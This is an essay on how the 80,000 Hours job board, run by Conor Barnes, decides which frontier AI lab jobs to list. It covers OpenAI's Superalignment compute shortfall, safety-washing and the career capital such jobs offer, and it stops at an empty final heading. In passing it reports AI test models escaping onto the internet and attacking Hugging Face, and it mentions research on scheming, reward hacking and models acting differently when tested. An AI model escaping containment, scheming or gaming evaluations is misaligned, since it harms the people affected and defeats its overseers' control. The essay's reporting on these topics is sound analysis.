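# Conor Barnes on whether to take a job at a frontier AI lab

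## Who Conor Barnes is and how the job board chooses jobs

Conor Barnes runs the job board at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems. He and his colleagues select the board's vacancies from other organisations' job pages. Some are at frontier labs, the companies building the most capable general AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours also counts advanced AI among the greatest dangers of the next decade, so Barnes is in the odd position of directing people who fear this technology to jobs at the companies building it. Critics have pressed him about this since early 2024.

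Barnes thinks some jobs at frontier AI labs are worth taking. He lists safety roles, which mainly aim to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and infosec (information security) roles, such as protecting a model from theft. He does not list the labs' capabilities roles, which mainly make AI systems more powerful or bring them sooner. He judges each role separately, so he can list a job at a company he thinks badly of, as he has with OpenAI.

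80,000 Hours came out of effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. It had recently grown to 50 staff when Koehler (2026) advertised its open positions in May 2026. The job board was part of its career services team, along with one-to-one advising and headhunting. Barnes joined as a software engineer after working at a startup and as a library cataloguer. 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* still lists him as Job Board Product Engineer, though he usually introduces himself as the job board manager. He has pointed out on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that he is not a careers adviser. He decides which vacancies thousands of people see, without knowing who they are or what else they could be doing.

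Barnes seems to have a lot of say over which jobs the board lists. In July 2026 the board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Explaining the change in 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), Barnes thanked colleagues for debating it with him and wrote that he had made the decision as job board manager. So he probably has similar authority over lab jobs, within whatever limits the organisation sets.

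The choice matters because of who uses the board. In the same post, Barnes reported that since 80,000 Hours turned its focus towards AI in 2025, roughly 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did). In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, the forum user Raemon (2024) singled out the board because it seemed to be the largest funnel of EA talent. That is one critic's impression, and the board probably influences some job seekers more than others. Barnes has guessed that more than 80% of senior hires in the EA movement happen without public advertisement, compared with about 20% of junior ones. If hiring for safety work at the labs is similar, his listings matter most to people early in their careers, who also have the least inside knowledge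 to judge them by.

### How a vacancy gets onto the board

A job can qualify for the board by helping to solve one of the problems 80,000 Hours considers most pressing, or by building career capital, which 80,000 Hours defines in the board's FAQ as the "skills, experience, knowledge, connections and credentials" a person needs to solve such problems later. Many jobs do both, but a job that builds career capital can appear on the board even if nobody at 80,000 Hours expects the work itself to do much good. The FAQ lists career capital as a primary benefit of most junior roles.

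Staff find vacancies by regularly checking the job pages of a list of organisations and by taking suggestions from outside experts, colleagues and the public. They then review each vacancy against the two grounds and publish the ones that pass, using a language model to help condense the job descriptions into bullet points.

Staff normally spend less than a minute on the details of a vacancy if they already know the organisation and the type of role. They look longer at an unfamiliar organisation or a doubtful role, and sometimes ask an outside expert or a colleague who knows the area. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are well known to the team, so a routine vacancy at one of them presumably gets less than a minute.

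In a minute, Barnes can read a job title, the name of the team and a list of duties, but he can't find out whether the team has the computers, staff or backing to do the work advertised. By July 2024 he was increasingly judging lab jobs by their team, so he does most of the thinking earlier, when he decides whether a team does real safety work. Checking another vacancy from that team is then mostly a matter of applying that decision. But the decision can become outdated, because a team can lose its leaders or its budget while its advertisements stay the same.

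The team works quickly because there are so many jobs to review. Even in biosecurity, a much smaller field than AI, Barnes's breakdown of the board's 2025 listings adds up to 287 jobs. According to the board's FAQ, good roles at large organisations may be missing because there are too many vacancies to go through, and the team has limited time and expertise.

Staff also rate the jobs they list, which affects what visitors see first. The default view sorts jobs by date and uses ratings to order some of the jobs within each day's batch. Two other views combine rating and age using a published formula, which adds one to the rating and divides the result by the number of working days since publication raised to a power. That power is 1.8 in the "Recent Ranked" view and 1.1 in the "Ranked" view. After ten working days, the divisor is about 63 in "Recent Ranked" and about 13 in "Ranked", so a highly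 rated job stays near the top for much longer in "Ranked".

If anyone catches a mistake, it is a reader, after the job has been posted. The FAQ has a form for reporting roles that foreseeably cause serious harm, and Barnes has asked forum users to tell him about jobs that look like safety-washing, meaning work presented as safety work that does little or nothing for safety. He has removed at least one job after a complaint. People who have worked in a safety-washed role are best placed to recognize it, but until May 2024 many former OpenAI employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

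### OpenAI in the spring of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment. Its job was to work out how people could control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

The team never got anything close to that, according to Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. AI researchers run their experiments on computing power, or compute, and OpenAI's managers reset each team's compute budget every quarter. Superalignment's budget was far below the promised share, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control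 a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

All the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back after a staff revolt. Ilya Sutskever, who led Superalignment with Jan Leike, had voted for the firing and never returned to work, which left the team without its most influential advocate. One source, however, said the trouble had been there from the start.

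The wording of OpenAI's promise gives it at most a weak excuse. One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant an equal share every year or a little for three years and much more in the fourth. On the second reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise by the spring of 2024, but it disbanded the team ten months after announcing it, so the fourth year never came. Later reporting suggests an even larger shortfall. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%.

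In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both resigned within a few days, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other parts of the company. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled for compute. OpenAI said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Axios also noted that Google and Meta had spread their safety staff around in similar reorganisations, so the move is weaker evidence that OpenAI neglected safety than the team's shortage of compute.

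Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers, from different teams, who had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, quit in April and said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI (artificial general intelligence, a single AI system as smart as any person) responsibly. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left after the May resignations, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

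In the same weeks, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company, and tied those agreements to their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Employees could lose that stake if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later criticised OpenAI. Mentioning the clause was also a breach. In a letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, noted that the restriction lasted for the rest of the employee's life.

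Altman said he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it, and had never enforced it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It also released most of them from the agreements, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

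This made it harder to choose jobs on behalf of strangers. A real safety team with famous leaders and a public promise behind it had failed to get the resources it needed, so an honest job description didn't guarantee that the job could be done. The silence of people who had left earlier had also become weak evidence that they had no complaints. Raemon said so explicitly, guessing that an earlier wave of departing safety researchers had mostly been under such agreements.

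### What Barnes has written about jobs at frontier labs

The record is thin. Barnes's known statements on the subject are forum comments, nearly all of them replies to critics.

- February 2024: Replying to a forum user called Remmelt, Barnes reported that the board had taken down a job for a prompt engineer and librarian because it fell below the bar. He also restored some missing links on the frontier labs' listing cards (a listing card is the short entry for a vacancy, with a description of the employer and any warning). The links led to 80,000 Hours' article on working at an AI lab, and staff had deleted them by accident. The board was more permissive then. In the same month his colleague Benjamin Hilton wrote that a lab job could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles".

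- 3 to 5 July 2024: Raemon's post called on 80,000 Hours to drop OpenAI altogether, and Barnes answered within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and said he had lost confidence that it would put existential safety first, meaning the prevention of disasters that could end humanity or ruin its future. He had already cut the OpenAI listings back to infosec and direct safety work after the news of that spring. He would not remove those. Over the next two days he explained how he judged particular teams and rewrote the warning on OpenAI's card. This exchange is by far the fullest account of his reasoning.

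- August 2024: He posted a further revision of the wording on OpenAI's card, setting the old text beside the new.

- July 2025: Geoffrey Miller, another forum user, accused the board of advertising capabilities work and lobbying jobs at AI companies. Barnes, in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, stated the policy in general terms: no capabilities roles at the frontier companies. He added that the board would not list a job it thought harmful in the hope that a well-meaning applicant would do less damage in it than somebody else.

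- July 2026: His post on the board's AI focus argues that transformative AI is close enough to outweigh most other causes. It does not discuss jobs at frontier labs.

Barnes does not appear to have written an essay on the question, either on the forum or on Parhelia, the Substack he names in his profile there. He may well have said more in conversation or on social media. His latest known comment on lab jobs is well over a year old, and the only ones that discuss a particular company in detail are about OpenAI as it was in the summer of 2024. He has written almost nothing about Anthropic and Google DeepMind beyond the general policy.

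Telling Barnes's opinions from his employer's also takes some care. In the July 2024 comments, he tends to write "I" when judging OpenAI and "we" when describing what the board does. 80,000 Hours has a long article on working at frontier AI companies, which the cards link to, and an FAQ that covers some of the same topics, including the rule that a listing endorses the role and not the organisation. Barnes cites both with approval, but neither is published under his name, and any claims in them that go beyond his comments are those of 80,000 Hours.

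## Telling a safety job from a capabilities job

From the outside, a safety role at a frontier lab can look much like a capabilities role, because both kinds of researcher write training code, run experiments on large models and try to change how the models behave. Barnes has to tell the two apart using an advertisement written by a company that wants applicants. Mistakes mattered less until 2024, because the board also listed lab jobs that weren't described as safety work.

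### How the list of lab jobs got shorter

In May 2023 Remmelt emailed 80,000 Hours to complain about the lab vacancies on its job board. These included jobs for an IT engineer to look after OpenAI's Macs and office network and an Anthropic product manager to build prototypes of new services. Staff took down one of the jobs Remmelt flagged, a software engineering post, because the advertisement now looked closer to capabilities work than the version they first received. Nine months later Remmelt found similar jobs still on the board.

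The non-safety roles at the labs were listed on purpose. In June 2023, Benjamin Hilton had argued that joining a high-performing team is one of the best ways to gain career capital, and that the top labs offered such teams and an excellent reputation. In February 2024, he defended listing non-safety roles at the labs for the readers who would benefit most from them. Barnes wrote that he agreed with Hilton, though he removed Anthropic's vacancy for a prompt engineer and librarian, whose duties included documenting best practices for customers' tasks. So in early 2024 Barnes apparently accepted that career capital alone could justify listing a lab job, but thought this job offered too little of it.

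By July Barnes had cut the OpenAI listings to infosec roles and direct safety work, dropping jobs that he described to Raemon as "more tangentially safety-related". Remmelt objected that this description understated how broad the old list had been, and quoted Hilton's defence of non-safety roles as evidence. On 19 July 2024 Remmelt also counted 33 Anthropic jobs still on the board but gave no breakdown, so many may have been safety roles. Still, the number is consistent with Barnes's announcement of a stricter rule for OpenAI and no change for other organisations.

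In July 2025, Barnes said his policy was not to post capabilities roles at any of the frontier companies. This is looser than the 2024 rule for OpenAI, which allowed only two kinds of job, because it excludes only one kind. A lobbyist or an IT engineer at Anthropic does neither safety research nor capabilities research, and Barnes has not published a rule for such jobs. But he added that he aims to post jobs that can contribute meaningfully to safety, which would probably exclude the IT engineer.

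### Why infosec is the easier case

Barnes argues that a person can do good work on OpenAI's infosec team even if OpenAI is a bad company. Even if OpenAI were reckless and did not care about existential safety at all, it would still not want its models to leak to competitors, so management would want its infosec staff to prevent theft. Barnes also thinks the world is better off if the models don't leak.

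This argument is strong because it relies on OpenAI's self-interest, which nobody in the debate doubts. Raemon had anticipated it and found it somewhat plausible, but objected on tactical grounds. Raemon thought OpenAI had exploited the EA movement, so the movement should put pressure on OpenAI and leave it to find its own security staff. Raemon admitted to having no decisive argument for this stance and did not press the point after Barnes replied. Elizabeth, another critic in the same discussion, also made an exception for security jobs. She thought any qualified safety researcher must already know that OpenAI is hiring, but a security specialist might never have thought of applying there.

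Barnes says a leak would be bad for the world but doesn't argue for it. The obvious reason is that a thief would get the model without its developer's monitoring and restrictions, so one more reckless group would have a powerful system. Somebody who thinks OpenAI is already about the worst possible owner will find this less persuasive. The argument applies fully to infosec staff who guard the model itself, but hardly at all to those who guard the payroll system.

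Security staff at a frontier lab now have to keep models in as well as keep thieves out, a part of the job that Barnes did not discuss. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open-source AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. OpenAI's *Research and releases* includes an announcement of stronger isolation for the environments where it trains and tests models. OpenAI also has selfish reasons to contain its models, but they evidently weren't enough to get the work done in time, which if anything makes a good security engineer there more valuable.

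### Safety roles without power

Barnes told Raemon that it was still good for talented people to take safety roles at OpenAI, even if he expected the safety staff there to lack political power and "play second fiddle to capabilities work". He accepted that this could make the jobs worse than similar ones at other companies.

Barnes didn't spell out why a powerless safety researcher would still be useful. The most likely reason is that some research helps even if the researcher's own managers ignore it. If a team at OpenAI publishes a way to catch a model that is deceiving its users, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can use it too. Forum users have suggested other benefits, such as having a potential whistleblower inside the lab, but Barnes didn't rely on those benefits.

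Rebecca, another participant in the July 2024 discussion, thought Barnes was still assuming too much. She argued that by listing a job, 80,000 Hours implies that a newcomer who knows nothing about the company's internal politics could do it well. That newcomer would be very surprised to learn that earlier staff had been unable to do the basics, and Rebecca pointed to the computing power that Superalignment never received. This is a real gap in the argument, because a team that management ignores can still produce useful research but may produce very little if management also denies it compute. An infosec team is less likely to be denied resources, because its managers want the result for themselves.

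### The Alignment Science vacancy

Raemon also asked Barnes what would show him that a role was safety-washing, or safety work in name only, since OpenAI could not make a job worth listing just by calling it "Alignment Science" (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend). Raemon worried that people who took such a job might not only waste their effort but also come away with a distorted idea of AI safety and become worse researchers than they would otherwise have been.

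The test case was a vacancy then on the board, for a researcher in Alignment Science at OpenAI. The advertisement gave six duties:

- writing code for training models
- running and analysing machine learning experiments
- writing other code, for example for interfaces through which human workers interact with the models
- working closely with a small team
- understanding the team's research plans well enough to help set priorities
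- designing new ways to use language models in alignment research

Only the last of these duties mentions alignment. The ideal applicant would want powerful AI to stay under human control, but would also want to "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish". Raemon guessed, with 60% confidence, that this was closer to a capabilities role with only a token commitment to alignment. Raemon argued that the mention of alignment was not reassuring, because OpenAI had used the word so loosely that it later had to coin "superalignment" for something closer to the original meaning.

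Barnes read the same advertisement from the top, where OpenAI described the team. Its researchers were looking for ways to make AI systems reliably follow human intent even when they become too capable for people to supervise directly. Given that purpose, he thought the duties seemed fine. This is reasonable up to a point, since alignment researchers do spend their days writing training code and running experiments. A list of duties like this one is therefore weak evidence either way, and the purpose of the experiments matters much more.

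Barnes declined to put a probability on the role being fake. Even a 60% probability would not have settled whether to list it, since a 40% chance of important safety work might be worth taking if a fake role does little harm. Raemon thought a fake role did considerable harm.

### Judging the team

Barnes was by then judging vacancies largely by their teams, and he gave Raemon his view of three at OpenAI. He was excited for people to join Alignment Science, and still thought it good for them to join Preparedness, whose job was to identify, track and prepare for catastrophic risks from frontier models. He was less sure about Safety Systems. He definitely wanted people working on some of its problems, such as detecting unknown kinds of harm and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails). But he saw an extra risk there that safety work would blend into product work, and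 said the board should perhaps list fewer of that team's roles. He already refused to list some safety-sounding jobs at OpenAI because he doubted their focus, but he didn't name them, so outsiders can't check how strict he was.

All this depends on trusting the team descriptions, as Barnes acknowledged. He did not expect them to be "straightforward lies", but he said the teams might lack the resources to meet their goals.

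Raemon replied that OpenAI had broken its compute promise to Superalignment, so its written statements, including its job descriptions, counted for little. Raemon then described three situations that look the same to an outsider. A team might study today's models and learn things that will help people control much more powerful ones. Another team might do the same work and believe the same thing, but be wrong about how much it is learning. Or the company might call the work alignment for good publicity. Barnes's trust in the job descriptions addresses only the publicity case, because a sincere but mistaken team will write the same description as a sincere team that is right. Somebody has to judge the research to tell those two teams apart. Barnes did not answer this in the discussion. In August he wrote that he suspected he and Raemon still disagreed on important things.

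However, he had said it would count against listing a team if the team had published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI had changed the team's stated goal to give safety less weight. He added that he would change his mind about Alignment Science if its published research did not match its description.

The publication test is the better of the two because outsiders can read the research and judge its quality. The stated-goal test is easy to pass, since any company can state a safety goal in a job advertisement. Neither test would have revealed the failure that started the argument. Superalignment had an explicit safety goal and published a major paper within six months of its launch, so it would have passed both tests while OpenAI was withholding its compute.

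### The same teams in 2026

Barnes has not published an assessment of these teams since summer 2024. OpenAI's pages contain enough information to apply his two tests again, though he might read the evidence differently.

OpenAI's Alignment Science team passes the publication test. The company's 2026 vacancy, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, cites the team's recent research on "confessions", which trains a model to report honestly, after answering, where it fell short. The research covers scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goal, and reward hacking, in which it gets a high score without properly doing the task. The research also matches the team's description, so it meets Barnes's extra condition.

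The team's stated goal is harder to judge. OpenAI now describes the work as training models to understand what users are really asking for, act on it within safety constraints, check what they did and admit their limitations. The description no longer mentions systems beyond direct human supervision, and the new wording would also suit a team building a better product, since customers want a model that does what they ask. A strict reader could fail the team on this. But the duties suggest safety work. They were mostly generic engineering in 2024, and now include building evaluations for scheming and covert actions, and monitoring that catches bad behaviour while a model is in use. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* also gives the wider Alignment team the goal of avoiding catastrophic behaviour and keeping systems controllable as they become more capable. On balance, the vacancy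 is better evidence of real safety work than the one Barnes approved, although the team also puts its methods into OpenAI's commercial models, which raises the separate question of whether alignment research speeds up AI.

The publication test is harder to run for the other teams. OpenAI listed 56 safety publications and announcements in November 2026. They include studies of whether a model's written reasoning stays useful for oversight, and of why AI agents behave differently in safety tests than in real use. Other items are not research, such as a policy on consistent safety standards and new protections for teenagers, so the number of research papers is well below 56. The list shows that OpenAI publishes a good deal of safety research, which answers part of Raemon's suspicion. But OpenAI doesn't sort the list by team, so it can't show that a particular team has published nothing for a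 year.

Before December 2025, a lack of publications from an OpenAI safety team would not have proved much. That month OpenAI opened an Alignment Research Blog. In *Announcing*, the forum post about the launch, a member of the Alignment team recalled finding more safety research at the company than expected. Much of it had no outlet because it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog, so Barnes's one-year limit could have ruled out a productive team.

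Some of the published work is also hard to classify. In one post on the new blog, OpenAI describes using a reasoning model to search users' reactions for subtle signs that a model failed them, including in ways they didn't notice. This could reveal the unknown kinds of harm that Barnes wanted people to look for, but a company would also do it to find out why its customers are unhappy.

OpenAI's Preparedness team does very well on the stated-goal test. *Data Scientist, Preparedness* still includes the sentence about catastrophic risks that Barnes quoted in 2024. *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* lists duties covering biological and cyber misuse, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that improves itself. But the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not, and that research leaders for cybersecurity,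 for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, separate senior people are now responsible for separate risks. The job ads are undated and may be older than the change. A team can therefore pass the stated-goal test while journalists and the company dispute whether it still exists.

The work itself has continued. The Next Web reports that in early August OpenAI slowed development of its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a critical threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 document that guides such decisions, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice. So a person in one of these jobs can supply the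 evidence for a pause but can't order one. Barnes described a similar position in 2024, when he said that safety staff might lack power.

Safety Systems has become too big to judge as a whole. In 2026 it contained at least four groups with their own vacancies, including Preparedness. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a new group with a very clear safety goal, which is to study how future AI systems could turn against people's intentions, long before they can do harm. The Agent Safety group aims to make severe accidents less likely while preserving the agents' ability to act effectively on their own, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*.

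The hardest case is Pretraining Safety, which works on models during the first and largest stage of their training. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* gives the goal as "safer, more capable base models", so half of the stated goal is capabilities work. The duties are nearly all about safety, such as predicting unsafe behaviour early and choosing training data that reduces later risk. But the researcher would be changing the same data and model designs that determine how powerful the model is. The organisation chart is less helpful than it used to be, because OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). By Barnes's method, the Misalignment Research job is easy to list, but the Pretraining Safety job is one to take to an outside expert, which takes much longer.

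## Weighing the harm, the good and the career capital

A job can be real safety work and still do more harm than good. OpenAI's Pretraining Safety team, for instance, may make the company's models safer while also helping it build the next ones sooner. Barnes has published some general rules about harm, but no detailed assessment of a particular job. He refers readers to 80,000 Hours' career review of the frontier labs for the longer argument.

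### Three rules about harmful jobs

The rules came out of the July 2025 discussion in which Geoffrey Miller accused the board of advertising capabilities work. Another forum user, Jason, pointed out that the board's tagline describes the jobs as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. Jason thought readers would assume that the world is better off if somebody does these jobs well than if nobody does them. If the labs are as bad as Miller thinks, the best remaining case for listing their jobs is that a well-meaning person would do less damage than the next applicant. Jason doubted that a public job board could make that clear. He argued that somebody who finds prison work deplorable would show low integrity by advertising guard jobs as handpicked careers in social justice.

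Barnes answered with three statements. The examples here are invented, since he gave none.

- **He would not list a net harmful job in the hope that the person who took it would do less harm than somebody else.** Suppose a lab wants a manager to keep its next huge training run on schedule. A worried reader might allow more delays for safety checks than a rival applicant would, but would still be helping to build the thing faster.
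- **He would not list a job that does good only if the person does it badly.** Suppose a lab wants a lobbyist to defeat a sensible safety law. A reader could help the world by missing meetings and losing the argument, but Barnes would not send anyone to do that.
- **He might list a job where the average entrant would do harm but a user of the board would do good.** Suppose a lab wants someone to choose the danger tests for its new models. A typical applicant might pick easy tests and give everyone false confidence, while a reader who worries about catastrophe would pick hard ones. Barnes said no real case came to mind.

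These rules don't simply maximise good consequences. If the usual hire for the training job would do ten units of harm and the worried reader only one, the reader would prevent nine units of harm by taking it. If the usual hire for the testing job would do one unit of harm and the reader one unit of good, the improvement would be two units. Barnes would refuse to list the first job and might list the second, even though the reader would make a much bigger difference in the first. His reason was that a net harmful job is "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". That is a reason not to advertise the job, but it doesn't settle whether a friend who knew the reader well could recommend it, or whether the reader could take it with a clear conscience.

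The testing example also resembles Raemon's view of OpenAI's safety roles in general. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need more context and skill than the job board selects for. They would have to get on with the company's leaders without losing their own moral compass, and be able to tell research that helps with existential safety from research that is mostly near-term capabilities work. Barnes is counting on his users' background in EA to make them better than the average entrant. That may be true on average, but the board is public and he doesn't choose who applies.

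### Does safety work speed up AI?

The main argument against lab jobs in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is that the work leaves everyone less time to reduce the risks from very powerful general AI. The labs are trying to build such AI, and nobody yet knows how to do so safely. Most of their staff bring it closer, either directly through research and engineering or indirectly by selling products, attracting investors and generally helping the company succeed. 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument very powerful and recommends avoiding such jobs unless the reader feels "awesome" about the company's leadership as a force for good.

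80,000 Hours makes an exception for roles aimed directly at catastrophic risks. Some of these roles might even slow progress down, and when they do speed it up, 80,000 Hours thinks they often reduce risk by more than the speed-up adds. It gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but admits that people disagree sharply about which research does.

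Much of Barnes's position depends on this guess. The case for infosec work mostly doesn't, since protecting the model's files adds little to what the model can do. The case for alignment research depends on it heavily when the researcher's methods go into a commercial product.

One part of the review also looks out of date. 80,000 Hours last revised it substantially in August 2024, when it reported that people generally thought post-training (work on a model after the first and largest stage of training) was less likely to hasten transformative AI than building bigger models. The following month OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its skill at mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning during post-training. Other labs soon built similar reasoning models. The fact that a job is in post-training is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless, and much alignment research also happens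 there. A reader should ask whether the methods used in the job make models more capable, and who else will get to use them.

80,000 Hours gives two reasons why faster progress might not be all bad. First, computing power could keep growing even if AI research slowed, so a later breakthrough might run on far more hardware and leave society less time to adapt. OpenAI has made a version of this argument. 80,000 Hours points out that Sam Altman's pursuit of huge computing projects is hard to reconcile with it, though that doesn't refute the argument. Second, an unusually responsible company might do good by staying ahead of careless ones. A reader can rely on this reason only if they can identify such a company, and Barnes has said he lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first.

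Safety staff can also do harm in less technical ways. In the July 2025 discussion, an academic recalled trusting OpenAI more after writing a report with some of its researchers, who did not know that the company's leaders were then writing clauses to punish departing critics. The academic suspected that the report had made OpenAI look more trustworthy to others as well. The academic also thought the flow of talent into the labs had weakened academic AI safety, because funders and researchers came to believe that the exciting work was elsewhere. This is one person's account and would be hard to measure, but counting only a researcher's technical output would miss both effects.

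### "Someone else would do it anyway"

80,000 Hours isn't convinced that taking a harmful job at a frontier lab makes no difference just because plenty of other people apply. A company that offers someone a job probably expects that person to do it better than the runner-up, and doing harmful work better causes more harm. The labs' high salaries and fast hiring also suggest that they are short of talented people, in which case another good hire adds to the total work done. 80,000 Hours also thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would otherwise do it.

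This fits Barnes's refusal to list harmful jobs on the chance that a gentler person would take them. The same doubt applies to good work, because a reader who takes a job adds little if the runner-up would have done it nearly as well. But 80,000 Hours says many safety roles are very hard to fill, since they require great skill, a detailed understanding of the risks and sometimes years of experience. If so, a strong candidate makes a real difference, which helps Barnes's case for safety roles, though a junior applicant who only just beats a hundred similar people makes much less of one.

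### If superintelligence cannot be aligned

Miller told Barnes he had a more basic objection, which was that the board's judgements assumed people could eventually align and control a superintelligence, at least in principle. He said he had never seen a serious thinker make a principled argument that this was possible in the long term. Miller concluded that if it isn't possible, all safety research at companies trying to build superintelligence is safety-washing, which gives people a false sense of security and encourages more capabilities work.

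Barnes does not appear to have answered, but another forum user, JackM, did. JackM thought alignment was possible, but wasn't sure how likely it was, and was most hopeful about using advanced AI to help achieve it. AI systems would help people oversee other systems and study their inner workings, and each generation that people managed to align would help align a more powerful one. JackM shared Miller's worry about extinction and gave it as the reason for wanting safety-minded people in these jobs.

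JackM's reply shows that people have plans, but it won't persuade Miller, because the plan requires building the advanced systems that Miller wants nobody to build. A better answer is that many safety jobs don't depend on alignment being possible. Infosec staff can protect a model from theft either way. People who test models for dangerous abilities can find evidence that makes a company slow down, as OpenAI did in August 2026. And if alignment really is impossible, the world badly needs somebody to demonstrate it, which may be easier with access to the most powerful models.

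Miller's point about false security is harder to dismiss, and it applies even if alignment is very difficult rather than impossible. A lab could make modest progress and use it to reassure regulators, investors and its own staff that it was safe to continue. Barnes hasn't said how he weighs that risk.

### What a lab job does for a career

Barnes defended the OpenAI listings in 2024 mainly on the merits of the work, but the job board also lists jobs for their career capital. 80,000 Hours thinks career capital can matter more than direct impact for people starting out, because junior staff usually accomplish less and have more years ahead to use what they learn.

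The case for working at the labs is that they build the most advanced models and employ many of the people who will shape how AI develops. Employees see what the systems can and can't do, and how commercial pressure affects decisions, long before outsiders do. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions two people who left OpenAI and used their experience elsewhere. Jade Leung, who led its governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. These are among the best outcomes, and nobody compiles a similar list of people who learned little or stopped worrying about AI.

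80,000 Hours takes seriously the danger that people who join a lab will stop worrying about the risks. It counts character as part of career capital, and some of the people it consulted warned against working at the labs because colleagues can change a person's mind through social pressure alone. It thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. But a smaller shift would still matter, because a researcher who believes in the danger but no longer thinks it urgent might stay quiet when they most need to speak up. The forum user yanni kyriacos added that 80,000 Hours aims at very young people, who may lack the experience to imagine resisting pressure at work, such as pressure to share a safety team's discoveries with capabilities teams.

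Pay makes it harder to leave. Miller complained of salaries above $300,000, and 80,000 Hours notes that pay packages often reward people for staying, at least for the first few years. Staff can give some of the money away, but some stay longer than they think they should. Governments and independent evaluators, two of the main alternatives that 80,000 Hours recommends, may also distrust applicants who have worked at a lab, especially those who still own part of it. Leung's career shows that this doesn't always prevent such a move.

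80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep friends outside the company, save enough money to quit, and watch for changes in their duties. It has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for different ones. So a reader who applies for a job that Barnes approved could be offered one that he would never list.

These warnings assume that the job at least teaches something. Rebecca, who had raised Superalignment's missing compute in the 2024 discussion, doubted even that. She argued that technical researchers can hardly build career capital if they lack the resources to do their work and have to become experts in office alliances instead. Some of those political skills would be useful in a government job, but they won't make anyone a better alignment researcher. Raemon's worry about safety-washed roles goes further, because a person who learns a distorted idea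 of safety research may carry it into every later job. Such a distorted idea is also harder to guard against than a loss of concern about AI, since the researcher still feels committed to safety and has no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

In a survey that 80,000 Hours quotes, an anonymous adviser argued that a slightly harmful job could be worth taking for the career capital. The adviser reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person in capabilities work would add roughly 1/6,000 to the field, while the experience might turn that person into a leader in safety. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule the idea out completely, but it is wary because people can use this reasoning to justify unethical actions, and it tells readers to try hard to build the same skills somewhere else.

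The adviser also said the part of the argument about speeding up AI did not apply to big actors such as major labs and funders. A job board that influences thousands of people is arguably closer to a big actor than to a single job seeker. That gives Barnes a good reason to be stricter about listings than a careers adviser might be with one client, though he hasn't made this argument.

### How OpenAI has treated its safety staff

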